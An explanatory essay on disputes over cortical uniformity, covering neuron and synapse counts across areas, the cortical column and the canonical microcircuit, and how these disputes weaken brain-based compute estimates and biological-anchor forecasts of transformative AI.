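# How disputes over canonical cortical circuits weaken brain-based compute estimates for AI

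## What are canonical circuits and brain-based compute estimates?

A canonical cortical circuit is a proposed standard wiring pattern of nerve cells that repeats, with small variations, across the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. A brain-based compute estimate is a figure, derived from facts about the brain, for how much computation an artificial system would need to match the human brain or to learn comparable abilities. Some people use these estimates to forecast when AI will transform the world. The circuit idea matters to these forecasters because nobody has measured a whole human cortex cell by cell, so they have to measure a small piece and make assumptions about the rest. Neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about how alike different parts of the cortex are.

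### The cortex

The neocortex makes up about nine-tenths of the human cortex, and "cortex" in this field usually means the neocortex. Most anatomists describe it as a sheet with six layers. Flattened out, it would cover 1,600 to 2,000 square centimetres, roughly a square 40 to 45 centimetres on a side. It averages 2.6 millimetres thick, according to *Length of the Neurogenic Period*, a paper on brain development.

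The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and about 16 billion of them are in the cortex, though the cortical figure is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion cortical neurons, and in all three the count varied between individuals by a factor of two or more.

A neuron signals by firing spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down a long fibre called the axon. The axon branches and meets other neurons at contacts called synapses, where an arriving spike can release a chemical that changes how likely the receiving neuron is to fire. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimates that the brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that neurons most plausibly average 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Excitatory neurons make their targets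 more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely. Most excitatory neurons in the cortex are pyramidal cells, whose axons often run to other layers and areas, while most inhibitory neurons act on cells close by.

Anatomists number the layers from 1 at the surface to 6 at the bottom. Layer 4 receives much of the signal from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. This layer is thick in areas that handle the senses and thin in areas that control movement. Anatomists use differences like these, along with differences in function, to divide the cortex into areas such as the primary visual cortex (V1), the auditory cortex and the motor cortex.

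### The canonical circuit idea

The areas of the cerebral cortex have roughly the same layered structure but do very different jobs. In *The search of “canonical” explanations for the cerebral cortex*, Plebe (2018) treats this as a paradox and traces some forty years of attempts to resolve it by finding one circuit that every area shares.

Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge introduced the phrase "canonical microcircuit" in *A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex* (1989). They recorded from inside single neurons in V1 of anaesthetised cats while sending a brief electrical pulse up the fibres that bring in visual signals. All 53 cells responded with excitation, followed by 100 to 200 milliseconds of inhibition. A model with only three populations of cells reproduced this behaviour: excitatory cells in the upper layers, excitatory cells in the deep layers, and inhibitory cells connected to both.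 In the model, most of the excitation that reaches a neuron comes from other cortical neurons. The thalamus supplies only the initial excitation, and inhibition keeps the mutual excitation from growing out of control. All the evidence came from one area of one species, but they pointed out that the pulse test would work in any other area, and that similar responses there would suggest similar circuitry.

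Fifteen years later, Douglas and Martin (2004) argued in *Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex* that the circuit applies more generally. They described an excitatory loop that earlier researchers had worked out in cat V1: thalamic input arrives in layer 4, layer 4 excites the upper layers, the upper layers excite layer 5, layer 5 excites layer 6, and layer 6 projects back to layer 4. They found the main elements of this loop in several other areas and species. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, doubt that the loop is that widespread, because V1 is perhaps the most extreme case of cortical organisation, with very densely packed cells and unusually distinct layers.

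The canonical microcircuit and the cortical column are often discussed together, but they are different ideas. A column is a vertical cylinder of cortex, a few tenths of a millimetre wide, whose cells respond to similar features of the world. The microcircuit is a pattern of connections among types of cell and has no fixed width. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, think the column has failed as a universal building block of the cortex. Some neuroscientists propose the microcircuit as its replacement, but it is still unknown whether the pattern holds across all mammals.

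### Three claims inside one idea

People who call the cortex uniform may be making any of three claims. *Uniform counts* means that equal patches of cortical surface hold about equal numbers of neurons and synapses. *Uniform wiring* means that cell types connect across layers in the same pattern in every area. *Uniform computation* means that every area applies the same operation, or the same learning rule, to different inputs.

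Any of these claims could be true while another is false, but writers can easily slide from one to another. *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, a 2024 paper on electrical activity in the primate cortex, goes from six shared layers to one common circuit that is "the fundamental unit for computation" within two sentences of its opening.

Layer 4 is thick in auditory cortex and thin in motor cortex, so signals from the thalamus may have to spread by different routes in a patch of each, even if the two patches contain the same number of neurons. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that early studies found 80 to 120 neurons in a cylinder of cortex 30 micrometres wide, in several areas and species, with V1 in primates as the main exception. But in monkeys, the pyramidal cells of layer 3 have more branches and more spines (the small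 bumps where most excitatory synapses land) in areas further forward than V1, so those areas may have the same number of neurons but different numbers of synapses.

A wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not how strongly, and connection strength can change what a circuit computes. In the 1989 model, upper and deep excitatory cells belonged to the same basic circuit, but their responses had different time courses, and Douglas and colleagues could reproduce the difference only by making one form of inhibition four times stronger on the deep cells. Different wiring can also produce similar results, at least on simple tasks. Plebe describes simulations in which Haeusler and colleagues wired about 500 model neurons according to cortical statistics and gave them tasks such as telling two sequences of spikes apart. The cortical network performed better than a fully random one, but barely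 better than a scrambled network in which each neuron kept its original number of connections.

### Measuring computation

The usual unit of computation in AI is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, uses a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for Nvidia's H800 AI chip in its cost estimates. Brain-based figures often differ by factors of a thousand or more, so researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

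Running compute is the rate, in FLOP/s, at which a brain or a trained model must compute to do its work. Training compute is the total FLOP needed to produce a capable system. Carlsmith gives the example of EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network that uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify one picture. At ten pictures a second, about the speed at which people can recognise images, it needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Training takes far more computation because it means running a system over and over and adjusting it along the way. Another of Carlsmith's examples, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, trained on about 5 million games. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a machine working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s about 16,000 years.

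Researchers have two main ways to estimate the brain's running compute. The mechanistic method starts from counts of neurons, synapses and spikes and assigns a number of FLOPs to each event. The functional method starts from the compute needed to imitate one brain region and scales it up to the whole brain. Both methods estimate an amount of compute that would probably be enough. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks would be enough for a similar bridge, but a cleverer builder might need fewer.

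### From a biological anchor to a date

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that forecasters use to guess how much compute transformative AI needs. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The anchor might be the running compute of a human brain, which the forecaster converts into training compute, or all the computation that animals performed during evolution. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains the approach for lay readers through its best-known example, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra.

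A forecast of this kind needs four inputs. The anchor supplies the required compute, C, which is the training FLOP that the job would take with the methods of some base year. The forecaster then projects three things forward: S(t), the dollars that a developer would spend on one training run in year t; P(t), the FLOP that one dollar buys; and E(t), algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods have reduced the FLOP needed for the same result since the base year. The predicted date is the first year in which

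S(t) × P(t) × E(t) ≥ C.

The price of compute depends partly on how much of a chip's peak speed a training run achieves, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI calculates the number of chip-hours by dividing the FLOP total by the chip's peak speed per second, by the fraction of that speed achieved in practice (0.15 to 0.35 for the main stage of training) and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour. It then multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly rental price. On H800s at a fraction of 0.25, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $225 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

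Suppose, for illustration, that an anchor gives a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, through both higher spending and cheaper compute. At that pace, the gap would close in about 4.7 years. If better algorithms also halved the requirement every year, the gap would shrink tenfold a year and close in 3.3 years.

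This procedure treats compute as the bottleneck. Karnofsky grants that it might not be, because developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to give a system a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and arranging those tries could be prohibitively hard.

### Where the two subjects meet

Forecasters can use a canonical circuit to estimate compute by measuring one patch of cortex, assuming the rest is alike, and multiplying. A repeated circuit appeals to neuroscientists for the same reason. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* makes the point that if the cortex is many copies of one block, neuroscientists can understand the whole sheet by studying the block and how blocks relate to one another.

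Brain-based compute estimates can now start from real measurements. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) maps a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The sample contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* puts it at about one-millionth of a whole brain. Multiplying the synapses by a million gives 1.5 × 10¹⁴, which is within the usual range for a whole brain. If each synapse passes on one spike a second, and imitating the effect of each spike takes one FLOP, the brain's compute is 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

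The same multiplication predicts 57 billion cells in the human brain, but direct counts find about 170 billion, including both neurons and other cells. Much of the shortfall is in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which contains most of the brain's neurons at a far higher density than the cortex. Applying the patch to the cortex alone avoids that mistake. The cortex's area and thickness imply a volume of about 420,000 to 520,000 cubic millimetres, and so about 6 to 8 × 10¹³ synapses, roughly half the earlier total. That estimate still assumes that one cubic millimetre from one patient's temporal lobe is representative of the whole cortex, including V1 and the motor cortex. Larger reconstructions have begun to cover more than one area. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, a 2025 paper, describes a reconstruction of more than 200,000 cells and half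 a billion synapses from V1 and three neighbouring areas, all of them visual and all from one mouse.

Uniform counts matter for mechanistic estimates, which multiply numbers of neurons and synapses. Uniform computation matters for functional estimates, which use the compute needed to imitate one region to estimate the compute for regions that do other work. Functional estimates also involve uniform counts, since neuron or synapse numbers often set the scaling factor. Neither kind of estimate uses uniform wiring directly, and it matters mainly as a reason to believe in uniform computation. Estimates of training compute carry over the assumptions of the running estimate, and they depend on uniform computation a second time if they also assume that a single learning rule serves the whole cortex.

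## Do equal patches of cortex hold equal numbers of neurons and synapses?

To test whether equal patches of cortex hold equal numbers of neurons, anatomists measure how many neurons lie under one square millimetre of surface, through the full thickness of the cortex. This count equals the number of neurons per cubic millimetre multiplied by the cortex's thickness in millimetres, so a thick area with sparse neurons can have the same count as a thin area with densely packed ones.

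### The 1980 counts

The claim of uniform counts rests mainly on *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, by Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980). They cut sections 25 micrometres thick, at right angles to the cortical surface, and counted every neuron in a strip 30 micrometres wide running from the surface to the white matter. They covered six areas (frontal, motor, somatosensory, parietal, temporal and V1) in mice, rats, cats, macaque monkeys and humans, using three macaque brains and two brains of each other species.

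Outside V1, they found about 110 neurons per strip in every area. Averages for single areas ranged from 102.3 in human motor cortex to 114.6 in macaque parietal cortex. V1 had about the same count as other areas in mice, rats and cats, but about 2.5 times as many neurons in primates, with 268 per strip in macaques and 259 in humans. Human cortex is up to three times thicker than mouse cortex, but its neurons are more spread out, so the number per strip is about the same.

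Several checks supported these numbers. Two observers counted the macaque brains independently and agreed. Rockel and colleagues at first counted only about 170 neurons per strip in V1 of one macaque brain, but then discovered that its sections were 15 micrometres thick instead of 25. The human V1 count was also low at first. They suspected that the small cells had not taken up enough stain, and when they restained the sections more deeply, the V1 count rose while the count in the neighbouring area stayed at about 110.

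The sampling is the weakest point. Rockel and colleagues counted ten strips per area in each animal (forty in each macaque), and each strip held about 110 cells, so the counts cover a minute part of the cortex. In 1955, Brody had counted neurons in much wider strips of human cortex. The motor, somatosensory and inferior temporal areas had equal numbers, but the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge on the side of the brain involved in hearing, had almost twice as many. Rockel and colleagues took their own human temporal sample from that gyrus and found only 108 per strip. They treated Brody's figures as broad support for their own and suggested that some specialised areas might hold extra neurons.

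A count of 110 neurons per strip equals about 147,000 per square millimetre on the slide, but the tissue had shrunk during preparation. Rockel and colleagues measured an 18 per cent loss in length in one human brain, so a strip of 30 by 25 micrometres on the slide had covered about 37 by 30 micrometres in life. If the other brains shrank equally, the living cortex had about 99,000 neurons under each square millimetre, or about 93,000 in the human samples alone. Multiplying the human figure by the 1,600 to 2,000 square centimetres of the human cortex gives 15 to 19 billion neurons, which is within the range of direct counts. A constant density can therefore give a reasonable total for the whole cortex even if it is wrong for many areas.

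### The challenge and the replication

Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*, compared whole-cortex averages in nine primate species and a tree shrew, a small mammal closely related to primates. The number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varied about threefold between species. The extra neurons in primate V1 cannot explain a difference that large. Even if V1 covered a fifth of the cortex in one species and almost none in another, and held 2.5 times as many neurons per square millimetre as the rest of the cortex, the first species' average would be only 30 per cent higher.

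Five years later, Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated the 1980 experiment with modern stereology, a set of sampling methods designed to count each cell exactly once whatever its size or shape. They confirmed the original result, finding an average of about 94,000 neurons per square millimetre (standard deviation 10,700) across motor, somatosensory, parietal and temporal areas in four species. This is within about 5 per cent of the 1980 figure after correction for shrinkage.

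Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos replied the same year in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* (2013). They did not dispute the new counts, which fell within the range they had measured themselves, but they objected that Carlo and Stevens had looked only at places where a section could cross the cortex at a right angle, which leaves out much of a curved sheet. They also pointed out that Carlo and Stevens had called the counts within the mouse uniform, although those counts differed by at least 50 per cent. Part of the dispute is therefore over how much variation the word "uniform" allows.

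### Why the methods disagree

Counting neurons in sections has several sources of error. Shrinkage packs more cells into each square millimetre, a slanted cut lengthens the path through the cortex, and a weak stain hides small neurons. Cutting also splits cells, so one nucleus can appear in two neighbouring sections. Counting every visible object of height h in a section of thickness T inflates the count by a factor of (T + h)/T, which is 1.4 for nuclei 10 micrometres across in a 25-micrometre section. Rockel and colleagues kept this error low by counting only cells that showed a nucleolus, a much smaller body inside the nucleus. The brain that they cut too thin by accident gives a rough check. If splitting had no effect, a count of 270 neurons at 25 micrometres should have fallen to 162 at 15 micrometres, and they counted about 170. The difference corresponds to an h of about 2 micrometres,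 or an overcount of roughly 8 per cent at 25 micrometres.

Herculano-Houzel's group uses a different method, the isotropic fractionator. They grind a piece of fixed cortex until only loose cell nuclei remain, floating in a known volume of liquid. They stain all the nuclei with a dye and mark the neuronal ones with an antibody, then count the nuclei in samples of the liquid to estimate the totals for the whole piece. Neither shrinkage nor split cells affects these totals. But grinding destroys the tissue's geometry, so they have to measure the piece's cortical surface area separately.

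Measuring surface area can cause large errors. In the mouse study, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues took surface areas from the drawings in a standard atlas, not from the four mice whose cells they counted. They also lost 24 to 32 per cent of the cells while slicing and dissecting, and corrected for this by assuming that every area had lost the same share.

How sparse a cortical area looks can depend on whether its neurons are counted by surface area or by weight. In *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates*, the owl monkey's motor cortex had 50,000 neurons per square millimetre, less than half the whole-cortex average of 106,000, but 41 million per gram, about three-quarters of the average of 55.6 million. It made up 8.6 per cent of the cortex's surface but only 5.1 per cent of its weight, which would make it thinner than average, although motor cortex is usually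 thick. The squirrel monkey's motor cortex, in the same study, was thicker than average, as expected. The owl monkey's motor area may have been overestimated, perhaps when the cortex was flattened, which would make the count per square millimetre too low.

Both counting methods seem to be sound. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* directly compares them in one chimpanzee, using dissolved tissue from V1 in the right hemisphere and stereology on sections of V1 in the left. Both gave about one billion cells, of which about 675 million were neurons. V1 is an easy test because a visible stripe marks its borders, and the methods agreed only for regions that researchers can identify accurately. The remaining disagreements probably come from where anatomists sample, where they draw borders and how they measure surface area.

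Older data should carry less weight than results from either method. Published estimates of neuron density in the human cortex were 8,750 per cubic millimetre in 1952 and 48,100 in 1953. That gap is larger than most of the differences between areas that anatomists now dispute.

### Differences between areas of one brain

The mouse study is the most complete survey of a single species. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues divided the cortex of each mouse into 18 areas and found a 4.5-fold range in neurons per square millimetre, from 24,900 in the orbital cortex at the front to 111,300 in the somatosensory area for the limbs. V1 had twice the neuron density of motor cortex but was only two-thirds as thick, so it held about 1.4 times as many neurons per square millimetre. The orbital cortex had the lowest count because it was both thin and sparse. Among areas at the top and front of the brain, thicker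 areas tended to be denser, whereas uniform counts would require them to be sparser.

The 4.5-fold figure exaggerates the conflict with Carlo and Stevens, who did not count the orbital cortex. In the mouse study's motor, somatosensory, parietal and auditory areas, which are closer to the ones they sampled, the figures range from about 60,000 to 111,000, a 1.9-fold difference. The highest figure is also uncertain, with a spread of 42,000 between mice. *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain*, a review that screened 101 papers, similarly reports densities from 48,000 to 155,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, but both ends match figures from the 2013 mouse study, so the review is not an independent measurement.

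For humans, the main evidence comes from one hemisphere. In *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013) cut the right hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman into 101 2-millimetre slices and dissolved the grey matter of each to count its neurons. The count rose from about 20,000 neurons per square millimetre at the frontal pole to 70,000 at the occipital pole, at the back of the head, and to more than 90,000 in V1. The rise from front to back remained when they left out the whole posterior region, so V1 and its neighbours don't fully explain it.

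These human figures are too low because tissue stuck to the blade. The laboratory counted 4.63 billion neurons in this hemisphere, compared with an average of 6.18 billion in others it had counted. If every slice lost the same share, scaling up to the usual total would raise the frontal pole to about 27,000 and V1 to about 120,000 without changing the ratio between them. The lowest value also comes from the tip of the brain, where slices run almost parallel to the surface and the surface area is hard to measure. Each slice also mixes several areas, which would hide some of the variation.

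Other primates follow a similar pattern. *Visual Neuroanatomy of Large-Brained Primates and Carnivores* reports that in both chimpanzees and macaques, neurons are denser than average in V1 and the primary somatosensory cortex and less dense in the primary motor cortex. Collins and colleagues found V1 in a chimpanzee up to about 3.5 times as dense as other areas, but this density ratio cannot be converted directly to neurons per square millimetre. In the owl monkey, V1 had 2.4 times as many neurons as motor cortex per unit of weight and 3.2 times as many per unit of surface area.

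Researchers who accept that counts vary still disagree about how they vary. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* fits smooth gradients to data that Collins and colleagues collected from galagos (small nocturnal primates), macaques and baboons. On this view, one developmental process lays down neurons across the whole sheet, and density depends on position. Anyone extrapolating from a sample could then correct for its position. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found no such gradient in the mouse, and instead divided the cortex into distinct zones. *Ubiquitous lognormal distribution of neuron densities in mammalian cerebral cortex* describes densities as lognormally distributed, based on data from seven species. In a lognormal distribution, most values are moderate and a few are very high, so an area picked at random will usually be less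 dense than the average area.

### Differences inside one area

Counts can also vary within a single area. In tree shrews, Rockel and colleagues counted 193 neurons per strip in the part of V1 that receives signals from both eyes and 110 in the part that serves one eye. They found no such difference in cats. In macaques, the count was the same in every part of V1 they sampled, but they could not identify the part that serves one eye.

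Rats provide a finer test because each large whisker has its own column in the somatosensory cortex, visible under a microscope. *Cellular organization of cortical barrel columns is whisker-specific* (Meyer, Oberlaender and colleagues, 2013) reports that the number of neurons per column rises about 2.5-fold from the whiskers at the top of the snout to those at the bottom, within the same animal. The columns also differ in width, so this result does not show that equal patches of surface hold different numbers of neurons. It does rule out a column with a fixed number of neurons, which some large simulation projects had hoped to copy across the cortex.

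### Synapses per neuron

Most of the evidence that layer 3 pyramidal cells have more branches and spines in areas forward of V1 comes from Elston and Rosa, who examined the basal dendrites (the input branches near the cell body) in macaques and marmosets. Branches and spines increased progressively from V1 to V2 and on through the more forward visual areas. *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* reports a similar pattern in a great ape, with more complex branches on layer 3 pyramidal cells in the prefrontal area than in the somatosensory, motor and visual areas. These measurements cover one type of cell in one layer, so they cannot give the total number of synapses in an area.

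Differences in neuron size could make synapse counts more uniform than neuron counts. Areas with densely packed neurons, such as V1, have smaller neurons, which tend to receive fewer synapses, while sparser areas have larger neurons. Across 25 primate species, including humans, synapse density varied by only 1.9-fold, and it was about the same in V1 as in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing. These measurements excluded layer 4, where V1 differs most from other areas.

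Ribeiro and colleagues found about 18,000 neurons and 46,000 other cells per milligram of human temporal cortex, or about 67,000 cells per cubic millimetre. Shapson-Coe and colleagues used electron microscopy to map a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex and found about 15 per cent fewer cells, a close match given the different people and very different techniques. Dividing the 150 million synapses in that sample by Ribeiro's neuron count gives roughly 8,000 synapses per neuron. V1 in the hemisphere Ribeiro's team studied had 58,000 neurons per milligram. If synapses were as dense there as in the temporal cortex, each neuron would have about 2,500.

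On these assumptions, synapses per cubic millimetre would be the same even where neuron numbers differed threefold. This matters because most mechanistic estimates of the brain's compute are made by multiplying the number of synapses, not neurons. The number of synapses under each square millimetre of surface would still vary with cortical thickness, which ranged from 2 to 4 millimetres in Ribeiro's slices. No one has yet published a comparable electron-microscopy count from several areas of one human cortex, which would test the assumption directly.

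### How far the counts vary

The table gives the highest count divided by the lowest in each comparison.

| Comparison | What they counted | Highest ÷ lowest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one area | Neurons per whisker column, rat | about 2.5 | Meyer and colleagues |
| Inside one area | Neurons per strip, tree shrew V1 | 1.8 | Rockel and colleagues |
| Between areas | Neurons per strip, macaque, without V1 | 1.05 | Rockel and colleagues |
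| Between areas | Neurons per strip, macaque, with V1 | 2.4 | Rockel and colleagues |
| Between areas | Neurons per mm², mouse, 18 areas | 4.5 | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2013) |
| Between areas | Neurons per mm², one human hemisphere | at least 3 | Ribeiro and colleagues |
| Between species | Neurons per strip, mouse to human, without V1 | 1.07 | Rockel and colleagues |
| Between species | Neurons per mm², whole cortex, nine primates and a tree shrew | about 3 | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2008) |

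Both camps accept that primate V1 holds far more neurons per square millimetre than the rest of the cortex, and that about 94,000 is realistic for the motor, somatosensory, parietal and temporal sites that Carlo and Stevens sampled. The 1980 study sampled the frontal and orbital areas at only one site, and the 2013 replication left them out. The available counts for these areas are mostly lower, and nearly all of them come from dissolved tissue. A stereological count of these areas, with the surface measured directly and a fractionator count from the same brain, would address most of the remaining disagreement.

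## Do columns exist, and is the wiring the same in every area?

Two patches of cortex can have the same number of neurons but different wiring. Much of the early evidence about wiring came from physiologists studying the cortical column. If the cortex consisted of many copies of one column, its wiring would be the same everywhere. Many neuroscientists no longer consider the column a universal unit, but they still think all areas share a wiring plan.

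### What Mountcastle, Hubel and Wiesel recorded

In the 1950s, the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single neurons in the somatosensory cortex of anaesthetised cats. As Haueis (2016) recounts in *The life of the cortical column*, each neuron responded best to one kind of stimulation, such as bending the hairs, pressing the skin or rotating a joint, and Mountcastle called this its modality. When he inserted the electrode at right angles to the surface, nearly all the neurons along its path had the same modality and responded to the same patch of the body. When he inserted it at 45 degrees, the patch shifted gradually as the electrode advanced. He published recordings from 685 neurons in 1957, according to *Parallel processing of cutaneous information in the somatosensory system of the cat*, and concluded that neurons of one modality form vertical columns no more than half a millimetre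 wide.

Anatomists at the time thought of the cortex as a stack of horizontal layers, and Mountcastle's co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper. He also had little anatomical evidence, because he couldn't find most of the electrode tracks when he sliced the brains. He and the anatomist Tom Powell then tested the idea in macaques. Two of the touch areas lie on a flat stretch of cortex, while a neighbouring one bends through 90 degrees. If columns existed, an electrode moving straight down would stay inside one column in the flat areas and cross several in the bent one. The recordings fitted this prediction. Most tracks in the flattest area stayed within a single modality, while tracks in the bent area passed through alternating blocks. But Mountcastle and Powell saw no boundary in the tissue where the modality changed, about every 500 micrometres.

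David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel applied the method to the visual cortex. In 1958 they discovered by accident that neurons in a cat's V1 respond best to an edge or bar at a particular angle. A cell they were recording began firing rapidly when the edge of a glass slide cast a thin moving shadow on the cat's eye. Successive cells along an electrode track perpendicular to the cortical surface tended to prefer the same angle.

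Hubel and Wiesel also suggested why cells with the same preferred angle might be grouped in columns. A layer 4 cell could respond selectively to a vertical bar if it received input from several thalamic cells whose small circular receptive fields lay along a vertical line. A cell in another layer could then respond to a vertical bar anywhere in a small region if it received input from several of these layer 4 cells. This scheme requires connections among cells with the same preferred angle, and a column keeps those connections short by placing the cells next to each other. The recordings made the scheme plausible, but Hubel and Wiesel had no direct evidence for the connections.

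Hubel and Wiesel's later results in monkeys fit the idea of a column less well. The preferred angle changed by about 10 degrees every 25 to 30 micrometres as an electrode moved sideways, and cells with similar preferences formed long, curving slabs instead of pillars. Cells that preferred the same eye formed another set of slabs, 0.25 to 0.5 millimetres wide. Hubel and Wiesel drew the two sets crossing at right angles in what became known as the "ice-cube" model. As of 1974, they could not tell whether the preferred angle changed in steps or continuously, and they conceded that the orientation system might not be strictly columnar.

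In a 1978 essay, Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex is built from minicolumns, vertical chains of about a hundred neurons each. Haueis and Margulies explain that he meant the minicolumn to solve the problem that columns lack visible boundaries, since strong vertical and weak horizontal connections could separate neighbouring units without them.

### The case against the column

The wiring of individual neurons does not fit this picture. Da Costa and Martin (2010), in *Whose cortical column would that be?*, laid the reconstructed axons of single neurons from cat V1 over maps of preferred orientation. An axon forms its synapses in clusters, and the largest is almost always the one around the neuron's own cell body. For pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, this cluster is about 600 micrometres wide, enough to cover every preferred orientation. A cell that prefers vertical bars therefore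 makes synapses among cells that prefer horizontal ones. Hubel and Wiesel's scheme fits layer 4 better, because the clusters there were about as wide as the patches of cortex that responded to a single orientation.

The case for minicolumns is even weaker. Da Costa and Martin cite an estimate that 92 per cent of the axon terminals inside a minicolumn come from cells more than 100 micrometres away. They also describe an experiment on slices of mouse cortex in which neurons in the same vertical bundle were no more likely to connect to each other than to neurons in adjacent bundles.

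Horton and Adams (2005) challenged the idea that columns have a function in their review, *The cortical column: a structure without a function*, relying heavily on comparisons between species. Ocular dominance columns, the slabs grouped by preferred eye, vary about twofold in width within one hemisphere of a macaque, and some species have none, which weakens researchers' presumption that they help animals see depth. Squirrel monkeys are an especially awkward case because they are primates. In *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2021) used a more direct marker of neural activity after silencing one eye, and still found no ocular dominance columns in the animals they studied.

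Rodents are the main counterexample for orientation columns. Neurons in mouse V1 prefer particular angles, but neighbouring neurons prefer different ones, with no obvious map, so a neuron can evidently become selective for orientation without belonging to an orientation column. In da Costa and Martin's view, the whisker columns in the rodent somatosensory cortex are a different kind of column, because they map the animal's face. Mountcastle's columns and Hubel and Wiesel's slabs instead divide up cells that serve the same part of the skin or the visual field.

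Until recently, most researchers thought that mice had no columns for eye preference either. Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025), in *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, imaged about 5,800 visually responsive neurons in layer 4 of each of nine mice while showing moving gratings to one eye at a time. Most neurons preferred the eye on the opposite side of the head, but patches about 160 micrometres across contained many that preferred the eye on the same side. The patches continued up into layers 2 and 3 and down into the top of layer 5. They disappeared when the researchers shuffled eye preferences among the neurons in the data, even when they swapped only nearby neurons. The strength of the pattern varied between mice. This result weakens the argument from rodents, since earlier researchers may have missed small columns. However, nobody has found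 a comparable map of orientation in mouse V1.

Some neuroscientists still think columns are useful. Bush and Mainen (2015), in *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network*, simulated a square millimetre of layers 2 and 3 in cat V1. Their network recognised noisy patterns faster and more accurately when similar cells sat together than when they were scattered as in rodents. This model shows a possible benefit of columns, but not that a cortex needs them to recognise patterns. *Columnar connectome* (2019) defends columns as units of less than a millimetre, mainly on evidence from the visual cortex of monkeys, where several imaging methods show patches of cells responding together. Both camps could accept that such patches exist in the sensory areas of cats and monkeys. They still disagree about whether the patches are the building blocks of the whole cortex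 in every mammal, and the evidence that they are is poor.

The lack of a standard column has little effect on compute estimates based on neurons or synapses per square millimetre. It does matter for estimates made by simulating one column and multiplying by the number of columns in the brain, because the result depends on the column width the modeller chooses. A column 0.5 millimetres wide has nearly three times the area of one 0.3 millimetres wide.

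### How the canonical microcircuit works

Da Costa and Martin recommended keeping the word "column" only as a metaphor and treating the canonical microcircuit as what repeats. The microcircuit is only a set of rules about which cell types connect, so overlapping axons and missing boundaries between columns aren't evidence against it.

In the three-population model of 1989, the excitation that cortical cells pass to each other, known as recurrent excitation, amplifies a weak signal from the thalamus. A simplified version with one equation shows how. Let I be the excitation from the thalamus and r the activity of the excitatory cells. Suppose that the connections among them return a fraction w of that activity as further excitation, after subtracting inhibition. Then

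r = I + w × r, and so r = I / (1 − w).

If w is 0.75, the cells respond four times as strongly as they would to thalamic input alone, and three-quarters of their excitation comes from other cortical cells. If w is 0.9, they respond ten times as strongly. Increasing w by 20 per cent, from 0.75 to 0.9, therefore makes the response 2.5 times larger, with no change in the wiring diagram. If w reaches 1, activity grows without limit.

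In the real circuit, the amplification is selective. Inhibition rises with the overall activity of the network and sets a threshold that cells must exceed to fire. Cells whose input matches a pattern stored in the excitatory connection strengths support each other and stay above the threshold, while weakly active cells fall silent. Silent cells don't affect the others, so the working circuit changes from moment to moment while the anatomy stays the same. Da Costa and Martin think this is how orientation selectivity can arise in the cortex from thalamic inputs that have none.

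Harris and Shepherd (2015), in *The neocortical circuit*, reviewed newer evidence, mostly from rodents, on the excitatory route from layer 4 through the other layers, and described the route by cell class instead of by layer. Excitatory cells come in three main classes. Intratelencephalic (IT) cells send their axons only to the cortex and nearby structures and occur in layers 2 to 6, including a special group in layer 4. Pyramidal tract (PT) cells are large cells in the lower part of layer 5 that project to the brainstem and spinal cord. Corticothalamic (CT) cells are in layer 6 and project back to the thalamus. Signals pass from the layer 4 IT cells to the IT cells of other layers, and from there to the PT cells, and few connections run backwards.

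Signals take a less sequential route than the diagrams suggest. Every cell class receives some input from outside the local circuit, and thalamic input can make PT cells fire without input from layers 2 and 3. Most excitatory cells also send signals to other areas, so information leaves the circuit at many points.

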